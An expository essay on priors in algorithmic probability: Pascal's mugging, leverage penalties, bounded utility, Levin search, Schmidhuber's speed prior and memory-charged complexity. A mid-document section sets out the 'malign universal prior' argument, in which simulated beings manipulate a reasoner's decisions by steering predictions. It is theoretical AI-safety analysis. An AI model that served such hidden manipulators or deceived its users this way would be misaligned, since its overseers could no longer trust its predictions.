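A probability of $2^{-10{,}000}$ seems harmless when we use it only for prediction. Like everyone else, someone who assigns it expects the stranger to walk away and do nothing. No hypothesis can give an observation a probability above 1, so long programs contribute less and less to the sum. The problem arises when we multiply the probability by utilities that have no upper limit. We could conclude either that the probability is wrong and should be nearer $1/N$, or that it is fine and the decision rule is wrong.

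### Charging for the computation

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay raises the possibility of penalizing time and memory. Suppose we divide a program's weight by its number of steps $t$, which amounts to one bit for each doubling of the running time. If it takes at least one step to simulate a person, a program with $N_p$ people in it runs for at least $N_p$ steps. The weighted number of people is then

$$\sum_p 2^{-|p|}\,\frac{N_p}{t_p}\;\le\;\sum_p 2^{-|p|}\;\le\;1$$

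and it stays finite when we rescale the weights to total 1. The exchange rate matters here. At half a bit per doubling we would divide by only $\sqrt t$, and the threat could still be worth about $\sqrt N$ lives.

The penalty also has to cover everything the program would go on to compute. When the stranger makes the threat, we have observed only somebody talking, and the $N$ people would die later. A prior that penalized only the computation so far would therefore barely lower the probability that the threat is real.

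Penalizing memory use helps less, because a program can simulate people one after another and reuse the same storage. It may need only about $\log_2 N$ bits to run long enough, so dividing its weight by the memory it uses would still leave an enormous threat.

Yudkowsky called the idea that larger worlds are less probable a hack that solves Pascal's mugging, and asked whether it was true. The same reasoning could lead us to believe that the sky is painted, or that the world runs on a coarse-grained simulation of a single mind instead of quantum physics. A penalty on large worlds would save us from giving the mugger five dollars, but that is not evidence that such worlds are less likely to be real.

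### The leverage penalty

In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky preferred what he called a leverage penalty, which the economist Robin Hanson had suggested. If the fates of $N$ people depend on one decision, very few people can be in a position to make it. Yudkowsky allowed for up to ten people sharing responsibility for an outcome and up to ten decisions settling each person's fate, so a randomly chosen person has at most a $100/N$ chance of being this important.

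The leverage penalty doesn't make a universe less probable for having $N$ inhabitants, but it makes it very improbable that I am the one on whom the rest depend. (This resembles an address cost, since it takes $\log_2 N$ bits to pick one person out of $N$ at random.) It therefore deals with the mugger about as well as a penalty on running time does, without making the galaxies any less probable than the backdrop. The leverage penalty would have to count moments of life as well as people, because a stranger who threatens to torture only the person in front of him, for $N$ years, gives that person no leverage over anyone else.

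A more serious problem is that evidence may never overcome this prior. Suppose the stranger offers to save a googolplex of lives and, when we refuse, opens a portal in the sky. Our prior for the offer being real was about one in a googolplex, or $10^{10^{100}}$, so we would need more than a googol bits of evidence to believe it. Yudkowsky's very generous ceiling on the likelihood ratio that a human brain could take in over a century is $10^{10^{26}}$, which is far too small. We would therefore keep refusing whatever the stranger did. A physicist with this prior would also have to reject a simple theory that fit petabytes of data if it implied that our descendants could create a googolplex of people, because people alive today could prevent those lives by destroying themselves.

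The penalty is mild with more ordinary numbers. Suppose the galaxies we can reach could support $10^{80}$ centuries of life, and the hundred billion humans who have lived so far determine whether they will. Yudkowsky estimates that the prior probability of being one of those humans is then around $10^{-68}$, a penalty of 226 bits, and looking around a room provides more evidence than that.

Yudkowsky later noticed that the evidence also changes the decision. If the portal is a billion times likelier when the stranger is honest, the probability rises from $1/N$ to $10^9/N$, and paying saves a billion lives in expectation. We should therefore pay, even though we remain practically certain that the stranger is lying. The expected number of lives saved doesn't depend on $N$, so the stranger gains nothing by naming a bigger number. Yudkowsky found this reasoning suspiciously clever. He wrote that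 if the sky split open, he would conclude that he had been wrong to assign such a tiny prior, but revising a prior in this way is not allowed under Bayes' rule.

The leverage penalty also cannot replace the penalty for length. If an offer to save $N$ lives has probability $1/N$, it saves one life in expectation, whatever $N$ is, so the total over infinitely many possible offers is infinite. If we apply both penalties, each program contributes $2^{-|p|}\times\frac1N\times N = 2^{-|p|}$, and the sum is finite. Yudkowsky thought combining the penalties was the best candidate he had, but called the problem wide open.

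### Bounded utility

We could instead leave the probability at $2^{-10{,}000}$ and limit how bad an outcome can be. If no outcome can be more than $10^{30}$ times as bad as one death, the expected harm from the stranger's threat is at most about $2^{-9{,}900}$ deaths. By de Blanc's theorem, a computable utility function has well-defined expectations under the priors he considered only if it has a limit of this kind.

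With a limit, additional lives must count for less and less as we approach it, so after the first $10^{30}$ deaths another $10^{30}$ would hardly matter. Many people find that hard to accept. The limit also has to be fairly low. If it were a googol deaths, a threat that took only 300 extra bits to specify would still carry an expected loss of billions of lives.

In a comment on *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, a 2022 post by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, one reader argued that unbounded utilities are acceptable as long as extremely good or bad events are sufficiently unlikely. The difficulty comes from the prior and the utility function together, so the mugging alone doesn't show which of them to change. To argue for penalizing hypotheses for computation, we need a reason, other than the awkward decisions they lead to, to think that worlds that take more computation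 are less likely to exist.

### A lower bound for sceptical scenarios

The mugger can raise the stakes almost for free because any scenario that someone can describe is only a limited number of bits longer than the ordinary one. Let $O$ be the ordinary view of the world and $S$ a strange alternative that also fits everything we have seen. If we can turn a program for $O$ into a program for $S$ by adding $c$ bits, then

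$$K(S)\le K(O)+c\quad\text{and so}\quad 2^{-K(S)}\ge 2^{-c}\,2^{-K(O)}$$

*A Lower Bound on the Probability of Skeptical Scenarios*, a blog essay, estimates $c$ for anything a person can think of. Its example is a three-eyed goddess called Beatriz, who created the universe and has a favourite number. Suppose somebody produced that number by mashing a number pad for an hour. At five digits a second, it has 18,000 digits and would take about 60,000 bits to store. But a shorter program can compute the ordinary universe, find the person thinking of Beatriz, and copy the scenario from there.

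To find the person, the program needs a time and a place. The universe is about $4\times10^{17}$ seconds old, so the right second takes about 60 bits. It takes 80 more to pick out the sun among $10^{24}$ stars and about 35 to pick one human out of $10^{10}$. The total is 175, which the author rounds up to 200. Under the universal prior, Beatriz is then at least $2^{-200}$ times as probable as the ordinary view, no matter how much detail we add. (The essay itself gives $2^{-400}$. It uses a prior that gives each complexity $n$ a share of $2^{-n}$ and then divides the share among as many as $2^n$ universes.)

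The estimate of 200 bits is surely too low, because the 25 spare bits would have to encode instructions for reading a thought out of a brain and turning it into a working universe. But those instructions are the same for every scenario, so the argument still holds with a larger constant.

A probability of $2^{-200}$ is about $6\times10^{-61}$, and the author doubts that it should affect anyone's everyday actions. Such a small probability becomes a problem when the stakes can grow without limit, as they do for Pascal's mugger. Penalizing running time would barely lower the probability of a scenario the size of our own universe. The program computes the ordinary universe and then another like it, which doubles the running time. With a penalty of one bit per doubling, this only halves the probability.

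### Is the universal prior malign?

Christiano argued in 2016 that some short programs contain reasoners who would try to manipulate anyone using the universal prior. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument in more detail.

A short program can simulate a simple universe and print what happens at one spot in it. Xu's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. Programmers have written it in six bytes, or 48 bits, in a suitable language. Xu allows eight more bytes for a starting pattern that gives rise to intelligent life and two for instructions to read a particular cell at regular intervals. The total is 16 bytes, though Xu considers anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes plausible, and nobody has shown that so small a pattern would produce intelligent life.

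Suppose intelligent beings evolve there and learn that their universe has simple laws. They can work out that this gives their universe a lot of weight in the universal prior. If they want to influence other universes, they can simulate ones in which somebody is about to base an important decision on that prior. They then set the cell so that the program's output matches everything this person has observed. When the person is about to decide, they change the output to whatever would make the person act as they wish.

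This will work only if the program is about as short as the programs that predict the same observations without simulators. A program that simulates our universe directly must also specify where in it the observations are. Xu guesses that it takes at least a megabyte to pick out someone who is using the prior for an important decision, so a thousand bytes to specify another universe would be small by comparison. The simulators can also save bits by ignoring everyone else. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior that favours them, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Considering only these cases gains them a factor of between a billion and a trillion, or 30 to 40 bits. That would be decisive if the programs were otherwise equally long, but nobody knows whether they are.

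Xu argues that a program that predicts well and then turns malign need not be longer than one that just predicts well. Its text contains only the laws, the starting pattern and the cell to read, with no instruction to turn malign, because the beings think of the plan themselves. Xu also considers whether they would evolve too late to control the simplest outputs, such as a cell read from the first moment. But a program that just predicts well also has to start reading late in its universe's history, and both programs can specify a late time while adding little length, by using a number with a short description.

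The influences of rival civilisations might cancel out, although weights fall so steeply with length that the simplest universe could have most of the influence over a given decision. The simulations would also take computing power that the beings could use for other things. The prior does not penalise this computation, but the beings might decide that the influence isn't worth the computing power. Xu treats that as an open empirical question, and grants that the whole argument may be irrelevant in practice because the universal prior is so hard to compute.

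Some critics think the argument has little to do with the universal prior in particular. Matolcsi (2024) says in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* that a more general argument can replace the part about Solomonoff induction. A reviewer of Xu's post blamed the combination of a preference for simple hypotheses and hypotheses that refer directly to the reasoner's own observations. Such a hypothesis has to explain why the observations belong to this reasoner rather than to some other person or thing, and "somebody is simulating this reasoner" is a short explanation. On this view, a speed prior could have the same weakness. Xu was more hopeful about penalizing running time, since the beings must evolve, learn physics and simulate other universes before they can predict anything, but conceded that a universe with very fast reasoners might still dominate.

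In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) partly retracts an earlier objection to the argument, which was that if the universal prior makes it probable that we are in a simulation, we should believe that too. The universal prior does not assume that the observer is a thinking being, so the observations could just as well come from inside a star or a cloud of dust. A program for our universe therefore needs extra bits to specify that they come from a thinking being. The simulators care only about decision-makers, so their program can leave out most of those bits. But we already know that we are thinking beings, and it seems wrong for the simulators' program to gain probability by explaining that fact.

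Wyeth also quotes a version by Wei Dai, in which the simulators' universe has the same laws as ours but a different starting condition. Suppose they build a trillion copies of our planet, and each copy takes as many bits to locate in their universe as the real one does in ours. If civilisations like theirs are reasonably common, the copies together would outweigh the original by about a trillion to one.

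Even so, Wyeth guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign "in practice". The simulators' universe would have to be simple and produce intelligent life early, since a very late time could take too many bits to specify. Its inhabitants would need a lot of computing power and a strong wish to influence universes they can never visit. Whoever used the prior would also have to be able to reason about them. Every important moment that passes without interference makes the hypothesis less probable, though only slowly. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index of the debate on the forum LessWrong, lists no later post, although an editor updated it in February 2026.

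In the comments on Wyeth's post, one reader proposed considering only programs below a fixed length that finish within a fixed time. Such a predictor has a bound on its total error relative to any program it considers, much like the bound for the universal prior. The time limit could rule out a universe full of simulators, but another reader objected that it would usually rule out our own universe too, just as a time limit ruled out the law hypothesis in the sky survey.

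## What happens when running time is charged as well?

A time limit rejects both a program that finishes one step late and one that would run forever. A gentler approach allows every program but gives it less weight the longer it runs. Most such proposals base the rate of reduction on a search method that the computer scientist Leonid Levin published in 1973.

### Levin search and Levin complexity

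Suppose we want a program that solves some puzzle, and we can quickly check whether a proposed solution is right. We can't try the programs one after another, because if one ran forever we would never get to the rest. Levin search instead runs them side by side and gives a program of $l$ bits a share $2^{-l}$ of the computer's time. (In a prefix-free code these shares add up to at most 1, so the computer can give every program its share.) A program that needs $t$ steps therefore finishes when the computer has done about $2^l\times t$ steps in total, and the base-2 logarithm of that total is $l+\log_2 t$.

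For example, a 20-bit program gets about one step in a million. If it needs 1,024 steps, the search reaches its answer after about a billion steps. A 25-bit program that needs only 32 steps gets there at about the same time, because its smaller share and its shorter run cancel. Levin complexity is the lowest such total for a given string of data:

$$Kt(x)=\min_p\{\,|p|+\log_2 t(p,x)\,\}$$

Here $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps that $p$ takes to print $x$. One extra bit of program length counts the same as a doubling of the running time, because each doubles the time the search takes. Showing that a prior should also treat them as equivalent requires a further argument.

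Unlike $K$, Levin complexity is computable. We can stop the search once a program prints $x$, because any program still running has a higher total. The computation may still take too long to be practical. *The New AI* guarantees that Levin search takes at most a constant factor longer than the best program for the puzzle, but warns that the constant may be huge. For a 1,000-bit program, it is $2^{1000}$.

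### The phases of FAST

In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), Schmidhuber imagined a "Great Programmer" who wants to compute every computable universe, including ours. A program that lists all strings in order of length would eventually print the history of each one, but it would need about $2^n$ outputs to reach a string of $n$ ones. Schmidhuber's alternative, FAST, is Levin search without a puzzle to solve. In phase $i$, it runs every program of length $l\le i$ for $2^{i-l}$ steps, writes down the output, and then begins the next phase from scratch.

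If a small code's only programs are 0, 10, 110 and 111, phase 3 runs them for 4, 2, 1 and 1 steps, a total of 8. Phase 4 runs them for 8, 4, 2 and 2 steps, a total of 16. Each phase takes twice as many steps as the one before. A program of $l$ bits that needs $t$ steps first succeeds in phase $l+\log_2 t$, rounded up, and succeeds again in every later phase. FAST therefore computes each universe as quickly as that universe's fastest program, apart from a constant factor, even though it computes all the others too. In *In the beginning was the code*, the transcript of a talk, Schmidhuber (2013) claims that FAST can be written in ten lines of code.

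To turn FAST into a prior, Schmidhuber supposed that the Great Programmer is less likely to pay for more expensive phases. If twice the cost makes a phase half as likely, phase $i$ gets a probability of $2^{-i}$. Within a phase, each program has its usual weight. The speed prior is then

$$S(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}2^{-i}\sum_{p\to_i x}2^{-|p|}$$

where the inner sum covers the programs that print $x$, or something that begins with $x$, in phase $i$.

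FAST needs about $2^i$ steps to get through phase $i$, and all later phases together have probability $2^{-i}$. So all the data that FAST cannot compute within about $n$ steps share a probability of about $1/n$, however much data there is. For a million steps, that is about one millionth. In Serious Science's *Speed Prior*, a lecture for a general audience, Schmidhuber compared this to the files on a computer. Most took microseconds to compute, some took seconds, a few took hours and very few took days.

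We can also sample from the speed prior with a coin. We toss it until it comes up heads and, if this takes $i$ tosses, set a limit of $2^i$ steps. We then run the machine, and whenever it needs another bit of its program, we toss the coin to choose the bit and halve the limit. The expected initial limit is infinite, because each possible $i$ contributes $2^{-i} \times 2^i = 1$ step to the average. Schmidhuber had already used a similar procedure, with an upper limit on running time, to search for the weights of small neural networks. He reported that on several toy problems these networks generalized far better than networks trained in the usual way.

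### Charging for each bit twice

The formula hides an oddity. A program of $l$ bits and $t$ steps starts to contribute in phase $l+\log_2 t$. In that phase and every later one, it adds $2^{-l}$ times the probability of the phase. If we ignore the rounding, its total contribution is

$$2^{-l}\sum_{i\ge l+\log_2 t}2^{-i}=2^{-l}\times 2\times\frac{2^{-l}}{t}=\frac{2\times2^{-2l}}{t}$$

A program's length $l$ reduces its contribution in two ways. A longer program gets a smaller share of each phase, so its output appears only in a later one, and it also has a weight of $2^{-l}$ within the phase. An extra bit therefore divides the contribution by four, while doubling the running time only divides it by two.

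Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proved this relation and proposed a variant that charges for each bit once:

$$S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p\to x}\frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)}$$

This prior still has the property Schmidhuber wanted, which is that all programs taking more than $t$ steps have a combined probability of at most $1/t$. The weights added up to at most 1 before running time was charged, and the charge reduces the weight of each of these programs by more than a factor of $t$.

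In the sky survey the two speed priors disagree. If we express each program's weight as a cost in bits and drop the constant factor, we get:

| Hypothesis | Universal prior | $S_{Kt}$ | Schmidhuber's speed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 1,000 | 1,400 | 2,400 |
| Backdrop | 1,200 | 1,230 | 2,430 |
| Recording | 1,000,000 | 1,000,020 | 2,000,020 |

Under $S_{Kt}$ the backdrop is $2^{170}$ times as probable as the law. Under Schmidhuber's Speed Prior the law is still $2^{30}$ times as probable as the backdrop. The Speed Prior penalises slow programs less, relative to long ones, than $S_{Kt}$ does. When we compare individual programs, its penalty is two bits for each bit of length, so doubling the running time counts only as much as adding half a bit of length.

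The double charge makes random data much less probable. A record of $n$ fair coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than $n$ bits, so the universal prior gives it a probability of about $2^{-n}$, while Schmidhuber's prior gives it about $2^{-2n}$. There are $2^n$ possible records, so their probabilities have a substantial total under the universal prior but add up to only about $2^{-n}$ under Schmidhuber's. After a hundred tosses, the hypothesis that the coin is random is about $2^{100}$ times less probable under Schmidhuber's prior than under the universal prior.

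In *Re: on formally describable universes and measures*, a message to an email list, Dai (2000) described what this implies for physics. Suppose two programs contain the same laws, but one takes its chance events from random bits on the rest of the input tape, while the other computes them with a pseudorandom generator, a subroutine whose output only looks random. The program that reads random bits is probably a little shorter, so the universal prior gives it more weight. Schmidhuber's prior gives more weight to the program with the generator, because every random bit divides the weight of a history by four and only doubles the number of histories. Everything that looks random would then come from a short computation, and in theory somebody could work out the entire history of the universe from a single tea leaf. Dai thought this absurd, and held that a new bit of information should only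 halve the weight.

Schmidhuber had replied on the list (2000) that other priors also give truly random universes a vanishing probability. This is true of each such universe taken alone, but Dai answered that the number of these universes cancels out the small probability of each. Under $S_{Kt}$ the two nearly cancel. Together, the $2^n$ histories lose probability only through the penalty on their running time, and the program with the generator is penalized for its running time too. So the case against real randomness comes from penalizing length twice, and a prior can penalize time without doing that.

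### What the speed priors can learn

The guarantee for $S_{Kt}$ is much like the one for the universal prior. If a program of $l$ bits prints the first $n$ observations in $t$ steps, then $S_{Kt}$ gives those observations a probability of at least $2^{-l}/t$, so its total loss is at most $l+\log_2 t$ bits. Suppose a 1,000-bit program prints the first $n$ observations in $n^3$ steps. After one million observations, the loss is at most 1,060 bits, compared with at most 1,000 for the universal prior. The extra loss grows only logarithmically with the number of observations.

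Filan and colleagues extended this to random sources. They measured a predictor by its total loss, with each prediction losing between 0 and 1, and compared it with a predictor that knows the true probabilities. Their theorem applies if a program can compute those probabilities, up to a constant factor, in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data. If the informed predictor expects to lose $L$ over $n$ observations, the predictor that uses $S_{Kt}$ expects to lose at most

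$$L+2D+2\sqrt{LD}$$

where $D$ grows like $\log n$. For a deterministic sequence, $L$ is 0 when correct predictions lose nothing, so the number of mistakes grows no faster than $\log n$. For coin tosses, $L$ grows in proportion to $n$ and the excess at most like $\sqrt{n\log n}$, which is a vanishing amount per toss.

Predicting with Schmidhuber's prior also leads to only about $\log n$ mistakes on a deterministic sequence that a program can print in polynomial time. For random sources, however, the same method of proof gives a bound that includes the entropy of the data. For a fair coin, that entropy is one bit per toss, so the bound grows too fast to guarantee anything. Filan and colleagues suspected that no good guarantee exists for this prior on random sources, but left the question open.

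Neither prior helps much with sources that are very slow to compute. If each observation takes twice as long as all the earlier ones together, $\log_2 t$ rises by more than one bit per observation. A predictor that always gives both outcomes a probability of 1/2 loses only one bit per observation.

Speed priors also change the ranking of hypotheses as data accumulate, even when the hypotheses make identical predictions. Under the universal prior, the ratio between the weights of two programs that print the same data stays the same. Under a speed prior, a program that takes $n^2$ steps to print $n$ observations loses weight relative to one that takes $n$ steps, by about 20 bits after a million observations and 40 after a trillion. The slower program may start with more weight because it is shorter, but it will eventually have less. Schmidhuber proved that in the limit, programs that are slower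 by an ever-growing factor contribute nothing.

The speed prior's weaker predictions don't rule it out as the true prior. Somebody raised this question in a forum discussion, *It’s the program length that matters not it’s time or memory performance*. The universal prior's guarantee covers more sources, so that prior is a safer choice for someone who has no idea how hard the world is to compute. But if the data came from a speed prior, predicting with that speed prior would be best. Schmidhuber also derived good bounds for data from a less efficient process, as long as the speed prior dominates it.

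The speed priors are at least computable. Filan and colleagues showed that a program can approximate Schmidhuber's prior to any accuracy in exponential time. It runs FAST for $k$ phases and adds up the contributions. The contributions still missing total at most $2^{-k}$, and a string of $n$ bits has a probability of roughly $2^{-2n}$ or more because some program stores it. About $2n$ phases are therefore enough. For $S_{Kt}$, their upper bound on the missing total falls only as $1/k$, because a great many long, fast programs might still contribute. The number of phases might then have to be exponential in $n$, and the number of steps doubly exponential.

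They also proved that no polynomial-time program can approximate either prior to any fixed accuracy. If one could, applying Putnam's construction to it would produce a sequence computable in polynomial time. The prior should make only about $\log n$ mistakes on that sequence, but the approximation would be wrong every time. Approximation is faster on sequences that a program can print in polynomial time. On these, approximating Schmidhuber's prior takes polynomial time, while approximating $S_{Kt}$, which has the better guarantee, takes exponential time.

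A method that Vovk published in 1989 is faster, running in polynomial time. Unlike $S_{Kt}$, it requires its user to choose in advance how much time the hypotheses may take, and it can fail on sources that need more. Filan and colleagues did not know whether their bounds on prediction could be improved, or how close the limits they had proved on computing time were to the true times. They also suggested averaging over whole probability distributions, giving less weight to those that take longer to compute, but left open how much computation this would take.

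### Schmidhuber's predictions about physics

If the history of our universe came from the speed prior, the universe should be unlikely to last many times longer than it already has. Once the computation has reached a given phase of FAST, the chance that it continues into the next is at most one half. So if each year of history takes about the same amount of computation, the chance that the universe will last $2^n$ times as long as it has so far is at most $2^{-n}$. The chance that it reaches an age of 14 trillion years, about a thousand times its present age, is at most about one in a thousand. Schmidhuber noted an exception, in which the early history was much harder to compute than the rest and we are still in the early part. He also conceded that the prediction cannot be verified.

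Another prediction is that nothing in nature is truly random. Physicists regard the moment when a neutron outside a nucleus decays as a matter of chance. According to Schmidhuber, a short and fast pseudorandom generator determines that moment, and perhaps links the decays of neutrons far apart. He thought that no one had found a pattern mainly because hardly anyone had looked, and he recommended re-examining decay records and measurements on entangled particles, whose results are correlated even over long distances.

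A failed search for such a generator would prove little. The second billion binary digits of $\pi$ look random, although a short program prints them. Gaps in the data can also hide a pattern. Someone who sees only 7, 19, 54 and 57, for example, may not recognize the numbers from 1 to 100. *The New AI* therefore calls the prediction verifiable but not necessarily falsifiable within any fixed time. In any case, Dai's argument gives us little reason to expect such a generator unless we accept the double charge.

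The prediction about quantum computers is easier to test. A quantum computer stores its data in qubits, systems with two basic states that can exist in combinations of both. An ordinary computer needs $2^n$ numbers to describe a general state of $n$ qubits, so 300 qubits need about $10^{90}$. Ordinary computers can simulate some quantum systems faster, but the running time of the best known general methods grows exponentially with the size of the system. *The New AI* therefore predicted in 2003 that large-scale quantum computation "will not work well". In his 2012 talk, Schmidhuber called it "sexy, but dead", and said that 15 was still the largest number a quantum computer had factored.

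By the end of 2025, quantum computing looked considerably more promising. Quantum Frontiers' *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (2025) describes experiments that test quantum processors on problems that are hard for ordinary computers. A team at Google suggested that its experiments might help chemists infer the structure of molecules from nuclear magnetic resonance data. Another use is simulating strongly entangled electrons in two dimensions, which can be very hard to do on ordinary computers.

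These results count against the broad version of the prediction, but not every version. In his lecture for Serious Science, Schmidhuber said that machines for simulating quantum systems "may work nicely", but predicted that universal machines that could break codes would fail. Also, "hard for ordinary computers" means hard with known methods, and someone may find a faster one.

It is also doubtful that the speed prior implies the prediction for machines of modest size, because it penalizes the logarithm of the total running time. Suppose the rest of the universe already takes $2^{400}$ steps, as in the sky survey. A 300-qubit computer might add something like $2^{300}$ steps for each operation, which hardly changes the total. The penalty rises noticeably only when a machine has well over 400 reliable qubits and runs a problem that has no shortcut. A thousand such qubits could raise it from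 400 bits to about 1,000. If a machine of that size worked as quantum theory predicts, that would be a much stronger objection to Schmidhuber's prior than any result from a smaller machine.

### Why compute more than one mind?

A prior that penalized only running time would favor recordings, and we would never learn anything. A stored program that prints the survey followed by a 0 takes the same time as one that prints the survey followed by a 1, so after any amount of data the next bit would still be equally likely to be 0 or 1. Speed priors avoid this problem because they also penalize length. The recording is a million bits long, and any reasonable rule is shorter.

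The penalty is much larger when the rule is quantum mechanics. The visible universe contains about $10^{80}$ particles. If an ordinary computer had to treat them as a single quantum system, with no shortcuts, it would need at least $2^{10^{80}}$ steps. Taking the logarithm still leaves a penalty of $10^{80}$ bits. The recording of the sky survey has a penalty of only a million bits, so it would now be overwhelmingly more probable than the law.

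With a penalty that large on the real universe, nearly any other program that produces the same experiences would be more probable. Suppose everything a person sees, hears and feels in a lifetime comes to $10^{18}$ bits, which is a generous guess. A program that stored all of it, without simulating a world, would have a penalty almost $10^{80}$ bits smaller than the real universe's. A program that computed the person's brain in rough outline, and made up sights and sounds as the brain needed them, would probably be much shorter than the stored lifetime and so more probable still. Yudkowsky gave this coarse-grained simulation of one mind as a reason to distrust penalties on large worlds. The person in it could read about quantum mechanics and even do experiments, but the program would calculate only the results that the person noticed.

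The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues for the opposite ranking. He thinks that scenarios in which I live in a simulation are less probable before any evidence than those in which I don't, because they are sceptical scenarios and all sceptical scenarios deserve a low prior. A speed prior on an ordinary machine doesn't penalise scenarios for being sceptical. It ranks them only by program length and running time, and the real world takes an enormous amount of time to compute.

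Schmidhuber could avoid this problem by denying that the universe does all that quantum calculation. He expected the true law to be a deterministic program with a modest running time, but no one has found such a program. He also said in his talk that a program for a universe like ours but without a particular person would probably be longer and slower than the original, because it is hard to edit one person out of a world that runs on simple laws. If so, it should be harder still to edit out everything except one person. A program that computes only a single mind runs faster, but it has to include rules for the behavior of friends, the contents of physics books and the weather, all of which the lawful universe produces without further instructions. That extra length could outweigh the advantage in speed if the penalty for time were a few hundred bits, but not if it were $10^{80}$.

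### A quantum machine, or more observers

If we measure running time on a quantum computer, the enormous penalty under $S_{Kt}$ drops to about 400 bits, because Lloyd's figure of about $2^{400}$ operations is for a machine of that kind. Suppose the coarse simulation of a mind takes $2^{80}$ steps, roughly $10^{15}$ a second for thirty years (an invented figure). Its penalty is then 320 bits smaller, so it is the more probable hypothesis only if its program is less than 320 bits longer than one that computes the universe and reads out the same person's experiences. Under Schmidhuber's prior the margin is 160 bits, and it is hard to believe that anyone could fake a whole world with so few extra bits.

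The choice of machine matters far more to a speed prior than to the universal prior. Changing the machine alters program lengths by at most the length of an interpreter, but an interpreter also slows programs down, and the invariance theorem puts no limit on that slowdown. Ordinary machines can usually simulate one another with a slowdown that is at most a fixed power of the running time, which multiplies the time penalty by a constant. When an ordinary machine simulates a quantum one, the slowdown can be exponential, as far as anybody knows. Here, the penalty is 400 bits or $10^{80}$ bits, depending on the machine.

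A correspondent put this objection to Schmidhuber in December 2000 and added a more extreme example, a computer that can duplicate itself whenever it reads a new bit of its program and run both copies at once. Such a machine can run all programs of a given length in parallel, and it computes everything much faster than FAST. A prior built on it could satisfy Schmidhuber's postulate about running time without implying that all randomness is fake. Schmidhuber (2000) replied that endless duplication leads to uncountable sets, which we don't need in order to explain the world, and that quantum physics doesn't require any machine more powerful than the ones in his paper.

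This may rule out a computer that duplicates itself forever, but it is a weak answer about the quantum one. Ordinary and quantum machines can compute the same things, but they differ in how long they take, which is what a speed prior measures. Choosing the quantum machine raises a different problem. The reason for choosing it is that physicists have found the world to be quantum mechanical, so a prior that was supposed to come before the evidence now depends on it. Solomonoff came to accept that people use what they know to choose a machine, but with a speed prior that knowledge can decide the whole question.

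Another reply is to keep the ordinary machine but count observers. Perhaps a slow universe should not lose probability if it contains correspondingly more people, since each of us could be any of them. We would then multiply a program's weight by the number of moments of experience it computes and divide by its running time. On the many-worlds view of quantum mechanics, the exponential running time produces exponentially many branches, and many of these contain observers. (Whether the branches themselves count against the theory is a question of parsimony.) If a quantum universe takes $2^{1000}$ times as long to compute as a classical one but also has $2^{1000}$ times as many moments of experience, the two have the same number of moments per step, and the penalty disappears.

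The number of observers need not match the amount of computation. The $2^n$ numbers that describe $n$ qubits are not $2^n$ separate inhabited worlds, and most of the calculation may go into things that no one experiences. Counting observers also favours minds that take little computation. A universe of $2^{400}$ steps with a hundred billion people in it uses more than $2^{360}$ steps for each life, while the coarse simulation uses $2^{80}$. By this measure, time is wasted on computing galaxies that nobody visits and atoms in more detail than anyone's brain can notice.

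## What happens when memory is charged?

Simulating a galaxy that nobody visits takes memory as well as running time, but the two are measured differently. Running time is the total for the whole run, whereas memory is the most that the program holds at once. For example, a program that tries every nine-digit combination on a lock takes at least a billion steps, but it needs room for only one combination at a time because it can write each new one over the last.

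A program can also save memory by recomputing things instead of storing them. For example, each cell in a cubic grid might be on or off, with its next state depending on its own state and those of its 26 neighbours. To find one cell's state after 1,000 steps, a program could store all the cells that could affect it, about eight billion, and update them together. It could instead work backwards. The cell's state at step 1,000 depends on 27 states at step 999, so the program works these out one at a time, each from 27 states at step 998, and so on back to the start. It never has to keep more than 27 answers at each of the 1,000 levels, so it needs only about 30,000 bits, including those that keep track of its place. But it works out the same states again and again, and takes more than $10^{1431}$ computing steps.

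### Adding memory to program length

Allender, Buhrman and colleagues (2002), in *Power from Random Strings*, defined a measure called KS, which charges for program length and memory together:

$$KS(x)=\min\{\,|d|+s : U(d)=x \text{ in space at most } s\,\}$$

Here $d$ is a program for a fixed universal machine $U$, and $s$ is the number of memory cells $U$ uses to run it. The 2005 version of *Power from Random Strings* counts only cells that can be both read and written, so the program's text adds to $|d|$ but not to $s$. The program also has to produce only one bit of $x$ at a time. A program that stores $x$ verbatim then costs the length of $x$ plus at most a constant multiple of the logarithm of that length, so no string costs much more than its length.

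KS depends on the machine more than $K$ does. Switching machines can change $K$ by at most a fixed number of bits, but it can multiply KS by a constant. If one machine needs 5% more memory than another for the same job, switching to it adds 50,000 bits to the total for a program that used a million bits of memory.

Levin complexity adds only the logarithm of the running time, while KS adds the memory itself. The logarithm came from Levin search, which divides its running time among all the programs. Memory doesn't have to be divided, because each program can reuse the same space. To try every program whose length and memory together come to at most $b$ bits, we write down a program of $l$ bits, run it with $b-l$ bits of memory, and stop it if it needs more. It might also loop forever, but it cannot run for much more than $2^{b-l}$ steps without repeating itself, so we can use a counter of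 about $b-l$ bits to decide when to stop it. Then we erase everything and write down the next program. The whole search needs at most about $2b$ bits of storage, however many programs it tries. Allender and colleagues state a related result, that a machine can decide whether the KS of a string is at least half the string's length, using memory proportional to that length.

This search only has to detect when a program exceeds its time or memory limit. It can do this even though, as one reader objects in the comments on Arbital's article, no general method can compute how much time or memory a program needs.

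Since a bit of program and a bit of memory take up about the same room in the search, it seems natural to charge them equally. If each bit of length halves a program's weight, each bit of memory then halves it too:

$$P_{KS}(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x}2^{-|p|-s(p,x)}$$

where $s(p,x)$ is the memory that $p$ uses to print $x$. This is a severe charge. Doubling the running time from $2^{20}$ to $2^{21}$ steps costs one bit under $S_{Kt}$, but doubling the memory from $2^{20}$ to $2^{21}$ bits costs more than a million. The search also gives only a weak reason to adopt it. It tells us how much storage somebody needs to find a hypothesis, and a hypothesis that takes a lot of storage to find could still be true. And the contents of a program's memory, like its steps, don't divide the probability any further.

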